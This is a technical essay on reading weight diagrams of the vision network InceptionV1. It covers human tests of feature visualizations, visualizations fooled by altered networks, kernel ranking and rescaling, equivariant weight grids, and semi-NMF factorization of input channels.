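Crowdworkers answered 67 per cent of questions correctly with synthetic reference images and 60 per cent with none. Photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images worked about as well as synthetic images alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 per cent. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. But the covered square had a fixed size and shape, so it couldn't always isolate the relevant detail.

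| Test | Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% | – |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | one strongest | 64% | 73% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | nine strongest | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

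The condition in the third row is the closest to a weight diagram, which normally shows one synthetic image per neuron and no examples of what fails to excite it. People were right 64 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but low, even on a test that used the clearest available photographs. The Circuits researchers knew their neurons far better than these participants did, but a reader who has only the published diagram is in much the same position as the participants.

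Later work suggests that even some of the higher scores overstate how informative the images are. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the first kind of test on two other networks, but replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range. These photographs give almost no information about the neuron, so people should have scored 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent on one network and 53.6 per cent on the other. The test still included the images that don't excite the neuron, and participants could use them to eliminate the wrong answer. Participants in the tests in the first two rows of the table could do the same, and three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said the weakly exciting images were important to their decisions.

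### Networks altered to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether a visualization could be completely wrong. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that makes a neuron behave one way on photographs and another way during visualization. A feather detector F and a donut detector D feed the new neuron A, and a classifier E gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the circuit works roughly as follows:

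B = ReLU(D - kE)

C = ReLU(F - k(1 - E))

A = B + C

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A copies the feather detector. During visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A copies the donut detector. The optimization therefore produces an image of a donut for a neuron that responds only to feathers in photographs. The researchers applied this method to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a second method, they made all 512 neurons in a layer of another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly the same image without changing its accuracy.

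These experiments show only that the method can fail, because nobody had sabotaged the InceptionV1 that the Circuits researchers studied. Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a problem in the unaltered network. They visualized the last-layer neuron for each class and compared how the network processed these synthetic images and photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for a cat photograph about as little as the activations for an airplane photograph would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

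This is a serious finding about visualizations of classes, but it doesn't directly apply to the labels on weight diagrams. Most of those labels are for hidden neurons, many of them in early vision, only a few layers from the image. The test didn't cover such neurons.

The 2023 paper also argues mathematically that knowing which images excite a neuron most and least, along with both activations, doesn't guarantee a better prediction for a new image than always guessing the midpoint, if nothing else is known about the neuron. For example, a neuron that gives 10 for a curve might give 9 or 0 for the front of a car, and the best image would be a curve either way. Reliable prediction isn't guaranteed even for a weighted sum of two or more inputs, because the extreme inputs reveal the sign of each weight but not its size. The argument assumes that a person can't see inside the network, but someone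 who draws the weights can. It is therefore a good reason to study visualizations together with the weights rather than alone. The researchers recommend visualizations for exploration, not for confirming a hypothesis.

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) extended the attacks to circuit diagrams. The researchers slightly retrained networks, mainly AlexNet, so that both the synthetic images and the photographs that most excited the neurons changed, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This makes it harder to check one kind of image against the other. The circuits leading to the altered neurons mostly stayed recognizable, so the researchers designed a second attack on the circuits themselves. This attack kept the final neuron's picture but replaced many of the neurons that appeared to feed it, and the new diagram looked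 as plausible as the old one.

Their diagrams came from an automatic method that ranks connections by estimated importance, not from people reading kernel maps. The attack also worked less well on several circuits at once, and the retraining changed the weights, so a diagram made afterwards describes a different network. The lesson for InceptionV1 is that a plausible story about several labelled neurons isn't strong evidence that it is correct.

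### Newer images and newer tests

The human tests of 2020 and 2021 assessed the visualization method of 2017, and better methods now exist. *VITAL* (2025) aligns synthetic images more closely with the statistics of real ones. In a study with 58 participants, people described its images more accurately than those of earlier methods, and its images of hidden neurons were also a better match for photographs that excited those neurons. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the covered-square test with 174 participants, using only neurons in the output layer, and found that the choice of visualization method significantly affected how often people answered correctly. The weak results for the 2017 images therefore apply to the pictures in the Circuits articles, but not to synthetic images in general.

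Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, question the idea of looking for a single best image. Optimized images can drift away from anything natural. A collection of photographs above some threshold has the opposite problem, because most of them may only just pass it, and a small change in the threshold can change the selection. They propose to sample images from natural ones reweighted by activation:

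q(image) ∝ p(image) × exp(β × activation)

Here p is how probable the image is among natural images, and β sets how strongly the neuron influences the choice. When β is zero, the samples are ordinary images. As β rises, images that excite the neuron become more common. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to that of natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They applied the method to DINOv3, a recent vision model, and drew the samples with a generative image model. They also visualized learned features instead of single neurons, because one neuron may represent several things.

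Colin and colleagues likewise tested learned features, in six recent vision models. Instead of choosing between two photographs, participants did harder tasks, either clicking where they expected a feature to fire in a new photograph or describing the feature in words. Each explanation combined a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature fired, so the study doesn't isolate the value of synthetic images. But it shows that people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand a feature. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet they were worst at predicting where those features fire, and their descriptions of those features agreed least.

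### What else supported the labels

The Circuits researchers used other evidence besides synthetic images for the neurons they studied most closely. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for calling certain neurons in mixed3b curve detectors, three of which use neither feature visualization nor the weights. Training photographs that strongly excited a detector contained curves in the expected orientation, while those that excited it moderately contained poorer or slightly rotated curves. The researchers also drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The detectors fired only near their own orientation and didn't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.

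Finally, they rotated photographs that excited one detector. That detector's response gradually faded, and the detector for the next orientation began to fire. This is a tuning test, a method from neuroscience that measures how a cell's response changes as one property of the stimulus varies. The test supports the labels of the whole family at once, since a mislabelled detector would fire at the wrong angle.

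These checks answer much of the criticism for curve detectors. They combine visualizations with other evidence, as Geirhos and colleagues later advised, and they cover moderate responses, which a maximally exciting image can't show. Olah and colleagues concede that some rare second stimulus could still excite the neurons. They also say that such tests take much more effort for complex neurons. For a dog-head detector, they suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles. The earlier defence for InceptionV1 as a whole, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, was more general. The researchers had looked at photographs across a range of activations and used diversity images, and they argued that it can be useful to think of a feature as a detector even if it isn't a flawless one.

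The label on a typical neuron in a weight diagram therefore has less support than the label on a curve detector. Three more of the seven arguments come from the weights: how earlier neurons build the detector, how later neurons use it, and whether a hand-written version behaves like it. The first two rely on the labels of other neurons. If those labels came from synthetic images alone, any errors in them carry over to these arguments.

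### When the weights are right and the label is wrong

Mislabeling a neuron doesn't change its weights. If a kernel map shows that mixed4a 143 excites a later neuron from above, this remains true whatever mixed4a 143 detects. Setting those weights to zero will still lower the later neuron's total when mixed4a 143 fires there. But if the label is wrong, a description of the connection in terms of image features will be wrong too.

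A reader who saw only the plain visualization of mixed4a 143 would take the connection to mean that the later neuron responds to the top of a dog's head above its centre. With the corrected label, the connection means that the neuron responds to fur there, which could also be on a dog's back. The correction changes the interpretation of the same weights from an assembled head to what may be little more than a texture.

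An incomplete label causes a different error. If a neuron responds to both windows and dog ears but its synthetic image shows only windows, its connection to a car neuron makes sense, but its connection to a dog neuron looks like a mistake or noise. A reader who keeps only the connections that fit the labels would discard a real part of the computation.

The weights sometimes show that a label is wrong, as when a neuron's synthetic image shows a curve but its large positive weights from line detectors lie in a straight row. This check is weak when the labels at both ends came from the same visualization method, because they may share the same bias. A stronger check measures how the input and output neurons respond to photographs and drawn stimuli, including some that should excite them according to their labels and some that should not.

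## Choosing connections and arranging them in grids

A neuron in mixed3a has 192 possible inputs in conv2d2, each with its own kernel map. Good labels make a single map readable, but 192 are too many to take in at once, so a researcher has to choose which maps to draw and how to lay them out.

### Ranking inputs by the size of their kernels

The Circuits researchers usually draw the inputs with the largest weights. They measure the size of a kernel map by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights:

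norm(i, o) = √( Σ W[dx, dy, i, o]² )

The sum runs over all cells of the map. Squaring removes the sign, so a strongly inhibitory input ranks as high as a strongly excitatory one. In a ranking by signed total, the most important inputs to neurons like the black-and-white detector would come last.

A map with its weight concentrated in one cell can have the same norm as a map with its weight spread over many. A 5 by 5 map with a single weight of 1 and 24 zeros has a norm of 1, and so does a map with 0.2 in all 25 cells. If the input neuron fires at strength 1 everywhere in the window, the first map adds 1 to the output neuron's total and the second adds 5. If it fires at that strength only at the first map's non-zero cell, the first map still adds 1 but the second adds 0.2. Neither map matters more on every image, so giving them the same rank is a reasonable compromise.

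The ranking tends to favor larger maps when the maps differ in size. Sizes can differ among the neurons that one neuron feeds, but not among its inputs. A connection from mixed3a to the 1x1 branch of mixed3b has one weight, while a connection to the 5x5 branch has 25. A single weight of 0.9 ranks below a 5 by 5 map filled with weights of 0.2. A list of the neurons that one neuron affects most strongly therefore partly reflects which branches they are in.

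Readers may also worry that researchers drew only the connections that suited their story. The Circuits researchers answered this with an interactive weight explorer. Clicking on a neuron's picture opened a page showing its 50 strongest connections to neurons in the previous layer and its 50 strongest to neurons in the next. Olah and colleagues linked neurons in their figures to these pages. Connections were chosen by the same rule on every page, so a reader could check whether a figure had left out a strong input that didn't fit the story. Fifty inputs are most of the 64 that feed a neuron in conv2d1 or conv2d2, but only a fifth of the 256 that feed a neuron in mixed3b.

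### How much of the weight a figure shows

Suppose that five of a neuron's 192 inputs have a norm of 1 and the other 187 have a norm of 0.2. A figure with five maps then includes every strong connection, each five times as strong as any it omits. But the squared norms add up to 5 × 1 + 187 × 0.04 = 12.48, so the five maps contain 5 / 12.48, or about 40 per cent, of the total squared weight.

| Maps drawn | Share of the squared weight | Share of the summed norms |
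|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 50 | 54% | 33% |
| 192 | 100% | 100% |

Which column matters more depends on whether the inputs vary independently or together. This comparison simplifies each kernel to a single weight equal to its norm. If the inputs vary independently and by equal amounts across photographs, each input's share of the variation in the output neuron's total is proportional to its squared weight. The five strong inputs then account for 40 per cent of the variation. If all the inputs rise and fall together, their effects add directly. The 187 weak inputs would then contribute 37.4 for every 5 from the strong ones if their weights had the same sign, but they would largely cancel if the signs were mixed.

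Anyone with the weights can calculate the first column's value for a real neuron, and printing it beside a figure would be useful. *Visualizing Weights* says its authors don't know how much of the computation lies in the long tail of small weights.

### Why a large weight may not be an important one

The size of a weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, as the earlier example of doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights showed. Any factor a > 0 works in place of 2, because:

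ReLU(a × z) = a × ReLU(z)

The neuron's activation is multiplied by a, and each later neuron still receives (W / a) × (a × activation) = W × activation.

Rescaling can therefore reorder the inputs of a later neuron. In this example, neuron A feeds it with a weight of 0.6 and neuron B with a weight of 0.3, and both fire at strength 1. Neuron A is then rescaled with a = 4:

| | A's activation | Weight from A | A's contribution | Weight from B | B's contribution | Largest weight |
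|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A |
| After | 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | B |

A figure limited to the strongest input would show A for one network and B for the other, although both compute the same function.

Every hidden neuron has a free scale of this kind. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) studied fully connected ReLU networks in which the input and every hidden layer have at least two neurons. They proved that each such design has a whole region of weight settings where the function determines the weights, apart from these scales and the order of the neurons within a layer. For a network in that region, the function determines the relative strengths of the cells in a kernel map, and only the map's overall strength is a matter of convention. Nobody has shown that InceptionV1 is such a network, and Grillo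 and Montúfar also found regions where the weights have further freedom even though no neuron is superfluous.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that rescaling a ReLU network leaves its function unchanged but alters gradient descent's steps. The scales of a trained network therefore depend on how it was initialized and trained, but this doesn't guarantee that two neurons in the same layer have comparable scales.

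One remedy is to take the activations into account. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing neurons from a network, proves that if neurons are ranked by the variance of their activations, rescaling can put them in any order. Multiplying this variance by the squared norm of the neuron's outgoing weights gives a number that rescaling doesn't change. The equivalent for weight diagrams is to multiply the norm of each kernel map by the standard deviation of the input neuron's activation over many photographs, which makes the factor a cancel.

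This correction works for comparing a neuron's incoming connections but not its outgoing ones, because each outgoing connection also depends on the scale of the receiving neuron. To compare those, one would also have to divide each by the typical size of the receiving neuron's total input.

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justified the choice of connections in figures like the one of the car detector, and tested whether size is a good guide in practice. In each of several networks, including AlexNet and Inception, they picked 60 neurons at random and deleted a growing share of the kernels leading to each neuron from all earlier layers. They then measured how well each neuron's activations on 2,000 photographs correlated with its original ones.

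Keeping the kernels with the largest average absolute weight preserved the neurons less well than choosing kernels by any of three gradient-based measures. One of these measures did slightly better than the others in some cases. It multiplies a kernel's output by the gradient of the chosen neuron with respect to that output, and averages the absolute value. If the kernel feeds the neuron directly, this is the average size of its contribution, which doesn't change under rescaling. With this measure, Hamblin and colleagues reduced the circuit for one AlexNet neuron from 12,864 kernels to 13, and the neuron's activations remained highly correlated with the original ones.

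Picking out important kernels by weight size was harder in this test than it is in an ordinary weight diagram, because the test ranked kernels across many layers. A large kernel may serve other neurons and matter little to the chosen one. Among the direct inputs to one neuron, the gap may be smaller. Another advantage of the norm is that it doesn't depend on a choice of photographs. But more recent work on circuits in vision models has moved away from it. For example, *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) sets the thickness of the lines between neurons by a sensitivity score.

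### From a row of maps to a grid

After choosing the inputs, a researcher can draw their maps side by side as small multiples, as *Visualizing Weights* does for mixed3b 342. A row of maps lets readers compare several of one neuron's inputs. A grid can cover two families of neurons, with input neurons as rows and output neurons as columns. Reading down a column shows how the network builds one output neuron, and reading across a row shows how it uses one input neuron. Unlike a single row, a grid can also be read diagonally to see what happens when both neurons change together, for example when both turn by 90 degrees.

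The diagonal is only meaningful if the neurons are in a sensible order. Training assigns channel numbers arbitrarily, so the Circuits researchers ordered their families by orientation or hue. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also used an automatic ordering to display the first layer of another version of InceptionV1. They sorted the neurons by the first principal component of their connections to the second layer, which is the direction along which those connections vary most. This tends to place neurons with similar connections near one another.

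### How curve detectors build larger curve detectors

The curve detectors in mixed3b are the best-known example of a grid. The family has ten members, each responding to curves in a different orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. Most of their input comes from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

Olah and colleagues begin with an early and a later curve detector with the same orientation. The 5 by 5 map between them contains an arc of positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or zero. When the early detector fires at a point on this arc, it has detected a short piece of curve tangent to the larger curve there. The later detector adds up these responses, so it fires most strongly when the pieces line up along the whole arc.

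Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the later one, again at every point along the arc. This likely helps the later detector distinguish curves that bend in opposite directions. An arch and an upside-down arch, for example, both run horizontally in the middle, so a line detector there would respond to both. The negative weights reduce the later detector's response to the one that bends the wrong way.

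If the two detectors have slightly different orientations, the map is often lopsided, with stronger positive weights on the side where they match better. For example, suppose the later detector responds to an arch, like the top of a circle. Near the arch's left end, the line slopes up to the right, as it would at the top of an arch turned slightly anticlockwise. An early detector for that turned arch therefore matches the left end better than the right, and should have its strongest weights there.

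Olah and colleagues built their grid from four curve detectors in each layer, each turned 90 degrees from the next, which gives 16 maps. The maps on the diagonal, where the orientations match, are excitatory, and the others are inhibitory. At each step along the diagonal, the arc of positive weights turns with the neurons. The arc of negative weights between opposite detectors turns in the same way.

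They say they selected these detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, to make the pattern easy to see. A turn of 90 degrees also helps because it moves every cell of a 5 by 5 map exactly onto another cell, while most other turns would put the weights between cells. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, and no two of them would differ by exactly 90 degrees. A grid of all ten detectors in the family should therefore look messier than a grid of the four chosen ones.

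The curve detectors are also in a branch with a bottleneck, so some resemblance between their maps is unsurprising. But a bottleneck doesn't force the map for one pair of neurons to be a rotated copy of the map for another pair, so training must have produced that relationship.

### Symmetries that a grid makes visible

Olah and colleagues call this relationship equivariance, a term from mathematics. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output in a corresponding way:

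f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve detectors, x is an image, g turns it by one step around some point, and f gives the activations of the family at that point. Turning the image moves the activity from each detector to the next one in the family. In the weights, equivariance means that a connection depends only on how the two neurons relate to each other:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here T replaces a neuron with its transformed version, such as the detector for the next orientation. If T is a rotation, the kernel map rotates too. In an exactly equivariant four-by-four grid of connections between curve detectors, the 16 maps would be rotated copies of only four patterns, one for each difference in orientation, so a reader would need to understand only those four.

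The simplest cases have a family on only one side of the grid. Colour-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, and there are versions for many orientations. The network combines them into colour centre-surround detectors, which respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it, and which look the same from every direction. The geometry determines what the maps should look like for green and purple:

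| Contrast detector | Where it should excite a green-centre detector | Where it should excite a purple-centre detector |
|---|---|---|
| Green left, purple right | to the right of the centre | to the left of the centre |
| Green above, purple below | below the centre | above the centre |
| Green right, purple left | to the left of the centre | to the right of the centre |
| Green below, purple above | above the centre | below the centre |

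In the first row, a green spot on a purple background has green on the left and purple on the right only at its right-hand edge. The published maps rotate around the centre as the contrast detectors rotate. High-low frequency detectors show the same pattern with rows and columns swapped, because in that circuit the inputs are the same in every direction and the outputs are oriented. Olah and colleagues describe this as "literally the same weight pattern transposed".

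Curve detectors combine in a similar way into circle detectors and into "evolute" detectors, which respond to curves that face away from the middle, like two brackets back to back. A left bracket excites a circle detector when it is on the left and an evolute detector when it is on the right. Because the same family of inputs can produce both shapes, the lists of strongest inputs alone might not distinguish them. Comparing grids from successive layers shows the same arrangement at several sizes, which is a symmetry of scale as well as of rotation. Small curves form a small circle in mixed3a, medium curves form a medium evolute in mixed3b, and large curves form a large circle and a large evolute in mixed4a.

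An even earlier circuit makes a similar distinction with short lines. Lines that run around the centre form a small circle, while lines that point away from it form a diverging pattern. For a given line detector, the two maps again differ in where its excitation is located.

Grids can also reveal symmetries unrelated to position. Colour centre-surround detectors occur in different hues, and Olah and colleagues drew the weights between two layers of them. Each detector is excited by the one with the same hue in the previous layer, inhibited by those with slightly different hues, and hardly affected by those with very different hues. When the detectors in both layers are arranged by hue, the grid shows an excitatory diagonal with an inhibitory band on either side. Shifting both detectors in a pair one step around the colour wheel leaves the connection between them about the same.

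In early layers, detectors for very different hues inhibit one another, but in later layers, which receive colours that the network has already separated, inhibition is mainly between detectors for similar hues. These detectors, too, were selected for their simple weights. Other detectors respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated connections.

The connections from colour-contrast detectors to line detectors combine two kinds of symmetry. Contrasts whose boundary runs along the line excite the line detector, and those whose boundary crosses the line inhibit it, whatever their colours. Arranging the contrast detectors by orientation and hue shows both symmetries, because the sign of the weights changes with orientation but not with hue. The line detector thus uses colour to find a boundary without being specific to any colour.

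In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs more common. One such pair detects a person beside an animal, with the person on the left for one neuron and on the right for the other. Human detectors excite each neuron on the side where the person should be and inhibit it on the other side. Other inputs, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse. The maps for the second neuron are roughly mirror images of those for the first.

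### How far the symmetry can be trusted

These grids greatly reduce the work needed to understand a network, but only after someone has found the families. Olah and colleagues found them largely by looking through neurons one at a time. They warn that some families are missing a transformed copy, and that one member may be connected slightly differently from the rest. A researcher who studies one member and assumes the others are copies would miss these exceptions.

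To check that they weren't fooling themselves, they trained a network roughly modelled on InceptionV1, forcing half the neurons to have 16 rotated copies and the others to ignore rotation. They predicted that it would learn the same families as InceptionV1. Its accuracy was very poor because they hadn't tried to tune it, but in mixed3b they found counterparts to InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries, oriented fur and small protruding curves. This is good evidence that these families are a natural choice for a vision network, but weaker evidence about the grids, because they compared what the neurons detect and not the weights between them.

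A more recent method, from *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), finds families automatically. It trains a small additional network on the activations of mixed3b. The network learns a set of features that it uses to reconstruct the activations for rotated and reflected versions of an image from the activations for the original. Each feature's responses to these transformations show its symmetries, and features with similar responses can be grouped into families. These families contain learned features instead of single neurons, so they don't translate directly into the rows and columns of a weight grid.

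*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) looks for symmetry in the weights of whole networks. It mirrors a trained network's filters from left to right and tries to match them to the originals by reordering the neurons. Networks trained on both photographs and their mirror images came close to a design with mirror symmetry built in. The 50-layer network ResNet-50 merged more easily with its own mirrored version than with a separately trained network. This suggests that the mirrored pairs in InceptionV1 are part of a general tendency rather than a few examples that happened to look good.

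### Why a symmetric network tends to have symmetric weights

A theorem offers an explanation. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved that if a network is equivariant, each of its layers is equivariant, provided its weights are identifiable. Weights are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by symmetries of the hidden layers. For ReLU networks, the standard symmetries are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive numbers.

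The argument is easiest to follow for a convolutional network that gives the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image:

1. Mirror every kernel in the network from left to right. The new network treats a photograph exactly as the old one treated its mirror image.
2. The old network gave the same answer to both, so the two networks compute the same function.
3. If the weights are identifiable, the new network must be the old one with its neurons reordered and perhaps rescaled.
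4. Each neuron a therefore has a partner P(a), which may be the neuron itself. Apart from scale, the map from P(a) to P(b) is the mirror image of the map from a to b.

The last line describes the pattern in the grids for mirrored neurons. The proof also applies to other transformations, but it requires the whole network to be exactly equivariant, and real networks are only approximately equivariant.

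Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the result with small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs. In the second half of training, they rewarded the networks for treating mirrored images alike, without imposing any structure on the layers. They then fitted a linear rule that predicted a layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original, and measured the relative error on new random-noise inputs. For comparison, they used top-to-bottom flips, which the networks hadn't been trained to ignore.

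| Classifier | Point of measurement | Error for left–right flip | Error for top–bottom flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | after the first non-linear step | 0.077 | 0.48 |
| Tanh | after the second set of weights | 0.054 | 0.38 |
| GELU | after the first non-linear step | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| GELU | after the second set of weights | 0.064 | 0.42 |

Tanh and GELU are the functions these networks used in place of ReLU. Both classifiers had learned the left–right symmetry inside their layers, but in the GELU network it was much clearer after the second set of weights. GELU and ReLU, written σ here, both satisfy the following identity:

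σ(x) − σ(−x) = x

Two neurons with opposite weights can therefore pass a number on unchanged, as if there were no non-linear step between the layers. This lets the network preserve a symmetry without giving each neuron a mirrored partner, which is one reason identifiability is hard to prove for deep ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar made partial progress by showing that identifiable settings exist for almost every fully connected design, but they didn't show that training reaches them. The theorem also doesn't explain how training produces the symmetric weights.

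For InceptionV1, the theorem is more relevant to mirrored neurons than to rotated ones. A mirrored photograph of a dog still looks ordinary, so a good classifier should give nearly the same answer for both versions. A photograph turned by 90 degrees is much less ordinary, so training put little pressure on the network to treat it like the upright version. This fits with mirrored pairs persisting into the middle layers while rotated copies are most common in early vision. But it means the theorem doesn't prove that the rotating weights of the curve detectors, the clearest symmetry in any of the grids, had to arise. They more likely arose because ordinary photographs contain curves in every orientation, so the network needs a detector for each and can build them all in the same way.

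## Reducing many input channels to a few factors

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to a change from fine to coarse texture, each in its own direction. Each can take input from all 192 neurons of conv2d2, which makes 2,880 connections to look at. A grid of two families doesn't help much, because the conv2d2 neurons aren't rotated copies of one feature. But many of the kernel maps look alike, so one-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can sort the input neurons into a few groups.

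### From kernel maps to a table

The researcher first arranges the weights in a table M, with one column for each input channel and one row for each combination of position and output neuron. For six output neurons with 3 by 3 maps and 192 input channels, the table has 6 × 9 = 54 rows and 192 columns. Each column contains the six neurons' weights for one input channel, as six kernel maps laid end to end.

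The factorization approximates this table with k factors:

M[(dx, dy, o), i] ≈ Σ S[(dx, dy, o), f] × C[f, i], with every C[f, i] ≥ 0

The sum runs over the factors f. For each f, the numbers C[f, i] form the channel factor, which combines the input neurons in fixed proportions. The numbers S for the same f form the spatial factor, which has a small signed map for each output neuron. With k = 2, the channel factors contain 384 numbers and the spatial factors contain 108, so 492 numbers approximate 10,368 weights. The researcher chooses k. A larger k can always fit at least as well, so a good fit is interesting only when k is small.

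*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced this method as semi-NMF and motivated it with k-means clustering, which sorts the columns of a table into k groups and replaces each column with its group's average. In the formula above, k-means would put the group averages in S, and each column of C would have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Semi-NMF lets a column belong to several groups, each to any positive degree. Applied to weights, it groups input neurons by how they connect to the output neurons.

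A factor can mix neurons that detect unrelated things. If an output neuron is excited by both fur and car wheels on the left, and inhibited by both on the right, the fur and wheel detectors have the same kernel map and end up in the same factor. *Visualizing Weights* warns that factors can be polysemantic for this reason, and gives boundary detectors as an example. Factorizing several output neurons together can help separate the detectors if their weights to another output neuron differ, as they would if that neuron responded to fur but not to wheels.

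### Fitting the factors

Ding and colleagues' algorithm alternates between the two sets of factors:

1. Run k-means on the columns of M. Set C[f, i] to 1 if input i is in group f and to 0 otherwise, then add 0.2 to every entry.
2. Hold C fixed and calculate the best S by least squares, which gives S = M Cᵀ (C Cᵀ)⁻¹.
3. Hold S fixed and improve C by multiplying each entry by a non-negative number, so that no entry can become negative.
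4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically about 100 times.

Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out a flaw in step 3. Once an entry of C reaches zero, multiplication can't change it, even if a later S would favour a positive value. They instead update one channel factor at a time. The software subtracts from M everything the other factors account for, which leaves a remainder R, and then sets:

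C[f, i] = max(0, Σ R[r, i] × S[r, f] / Σ S[r, f]²)

Both sums run over the rows r. The fraction is the ordinary least-squares solution, and the maximum sets it to zero if it is negative. In their experience, this also converges much faster.

Neither algorithm is sure to find the best factorization. Gillis and Kumar proved that finding it is NP-hard even with a single factor, so no known method is fast in every case. Some tables have no best factorization, because the error can always be made a little smaller. It therefore makes sense to run the software from several starting points and check that the same groups appear.

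### Why the channel factors have no negative weights

If only the quality of the fit mattered, singular value decomposition (SVD) would be the better choice. It gives the smallest squared error possible for any k, and it can be calculated directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting each column's average. Both allow negative numbers in the channel factors, which makes the factors hard to name. Suppose one output neuron has these weights from four input channels:

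| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.8 | -1 | -0.5 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | -1 | -0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |

SVD reproduces the table exactly with one component, the product of a channel factor and a spatial factor. Apart from scale, these are (1, 0.8, -1, -0.5) and (1, 0, -1). PCA gives the same answer because every column averages zero. Reversing the signs of both factors leaves their product unchanged, so the choice of which channels count as positive is arbitrary.

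The component also measures a difference. If channels 1 and 2 detect fine texture and channels 3 and 4 detect coarse texture, its value is zero when there is no texture and when channels 1 and 3 both fire at strength 1. An image optimized for this component would show fine texture and represent coarse texture only by leaving it out.

Two non-negative channel factors, (1, 0.8, 0, 0) for fine texture and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for coarse texture, also reproduce the table, with spatial factors (1, 0, -1) and (-1, 0, 1). Fine texture on the left excites the neuron and fine texture on the right inhibits it, while coarse texture does the opposite. Because ReLU removes negative activations, the contributions to a non-negative factor can't cancel, so its total is zero only when none of its neurons fire.

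In the example, one-sided NMF needs one more factor than SVD. A single non-negative factor could account for at most 57 per cent of the squared weight in the table, by covering only channels 1 and 2. Gillis and Kumar proved that if SVD reproduces a table exactly with k components, one-sided NMF can do so with at most k + 1. It can avoid the extra factor only if all the non-zero columns point broadly the same way, so that they lie strictly on one side of some plane through zero. The example doesn't meet this condition because channels 1 and 3 have exactly opposite columns.

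The constraint may increase the error very little when the fit is approximate. Ding and colleagues fitted a table of five rows and seven columns using two factors for each method, and the error was 0.27940 for SVD and 0.27944 for semi-NMF.

### Choosing among equally good answers

Non-negativity alone doesn't determine the channel factors. Adding 2 to every entry of both factors in the example gives (3, 2.8, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 3, 2.5). On the left, the neuron's weights are the first factor minus the second, which is still (1, 0.8, -1, -0.5). The fit remains perfect, but both factors now mix fine and coarse texture, and images made from them could look nearly the same.

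This happens because the two spatial factors add up to zero, so anything added to both channel factors cancels. Gillis and Kumar use the same cancellation to prove that one extra factor is enough. For each column, they add a large enough constant to every factor's entry to remove the negative numbers, and they choose the spatial factors so that the constant has no effect. The ambiguity is most troublesome when two spatial factors are nearly opposite, as they are for the texture neurons in mixed3a.

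A remedy is to separate excitation from inhibition before the factorization. The software splits M into a table of its positive weights and a table of the sizes of its negative weights, and stacks one on top of the other. RDocumentation's *nneg*, a manual page for an NMF package in the R programming language, calls this transformation "posneg". It doubles the number of rows:

| Row | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
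|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, excitation | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, inhibition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Middle, both rows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, excitation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right, inhibition | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

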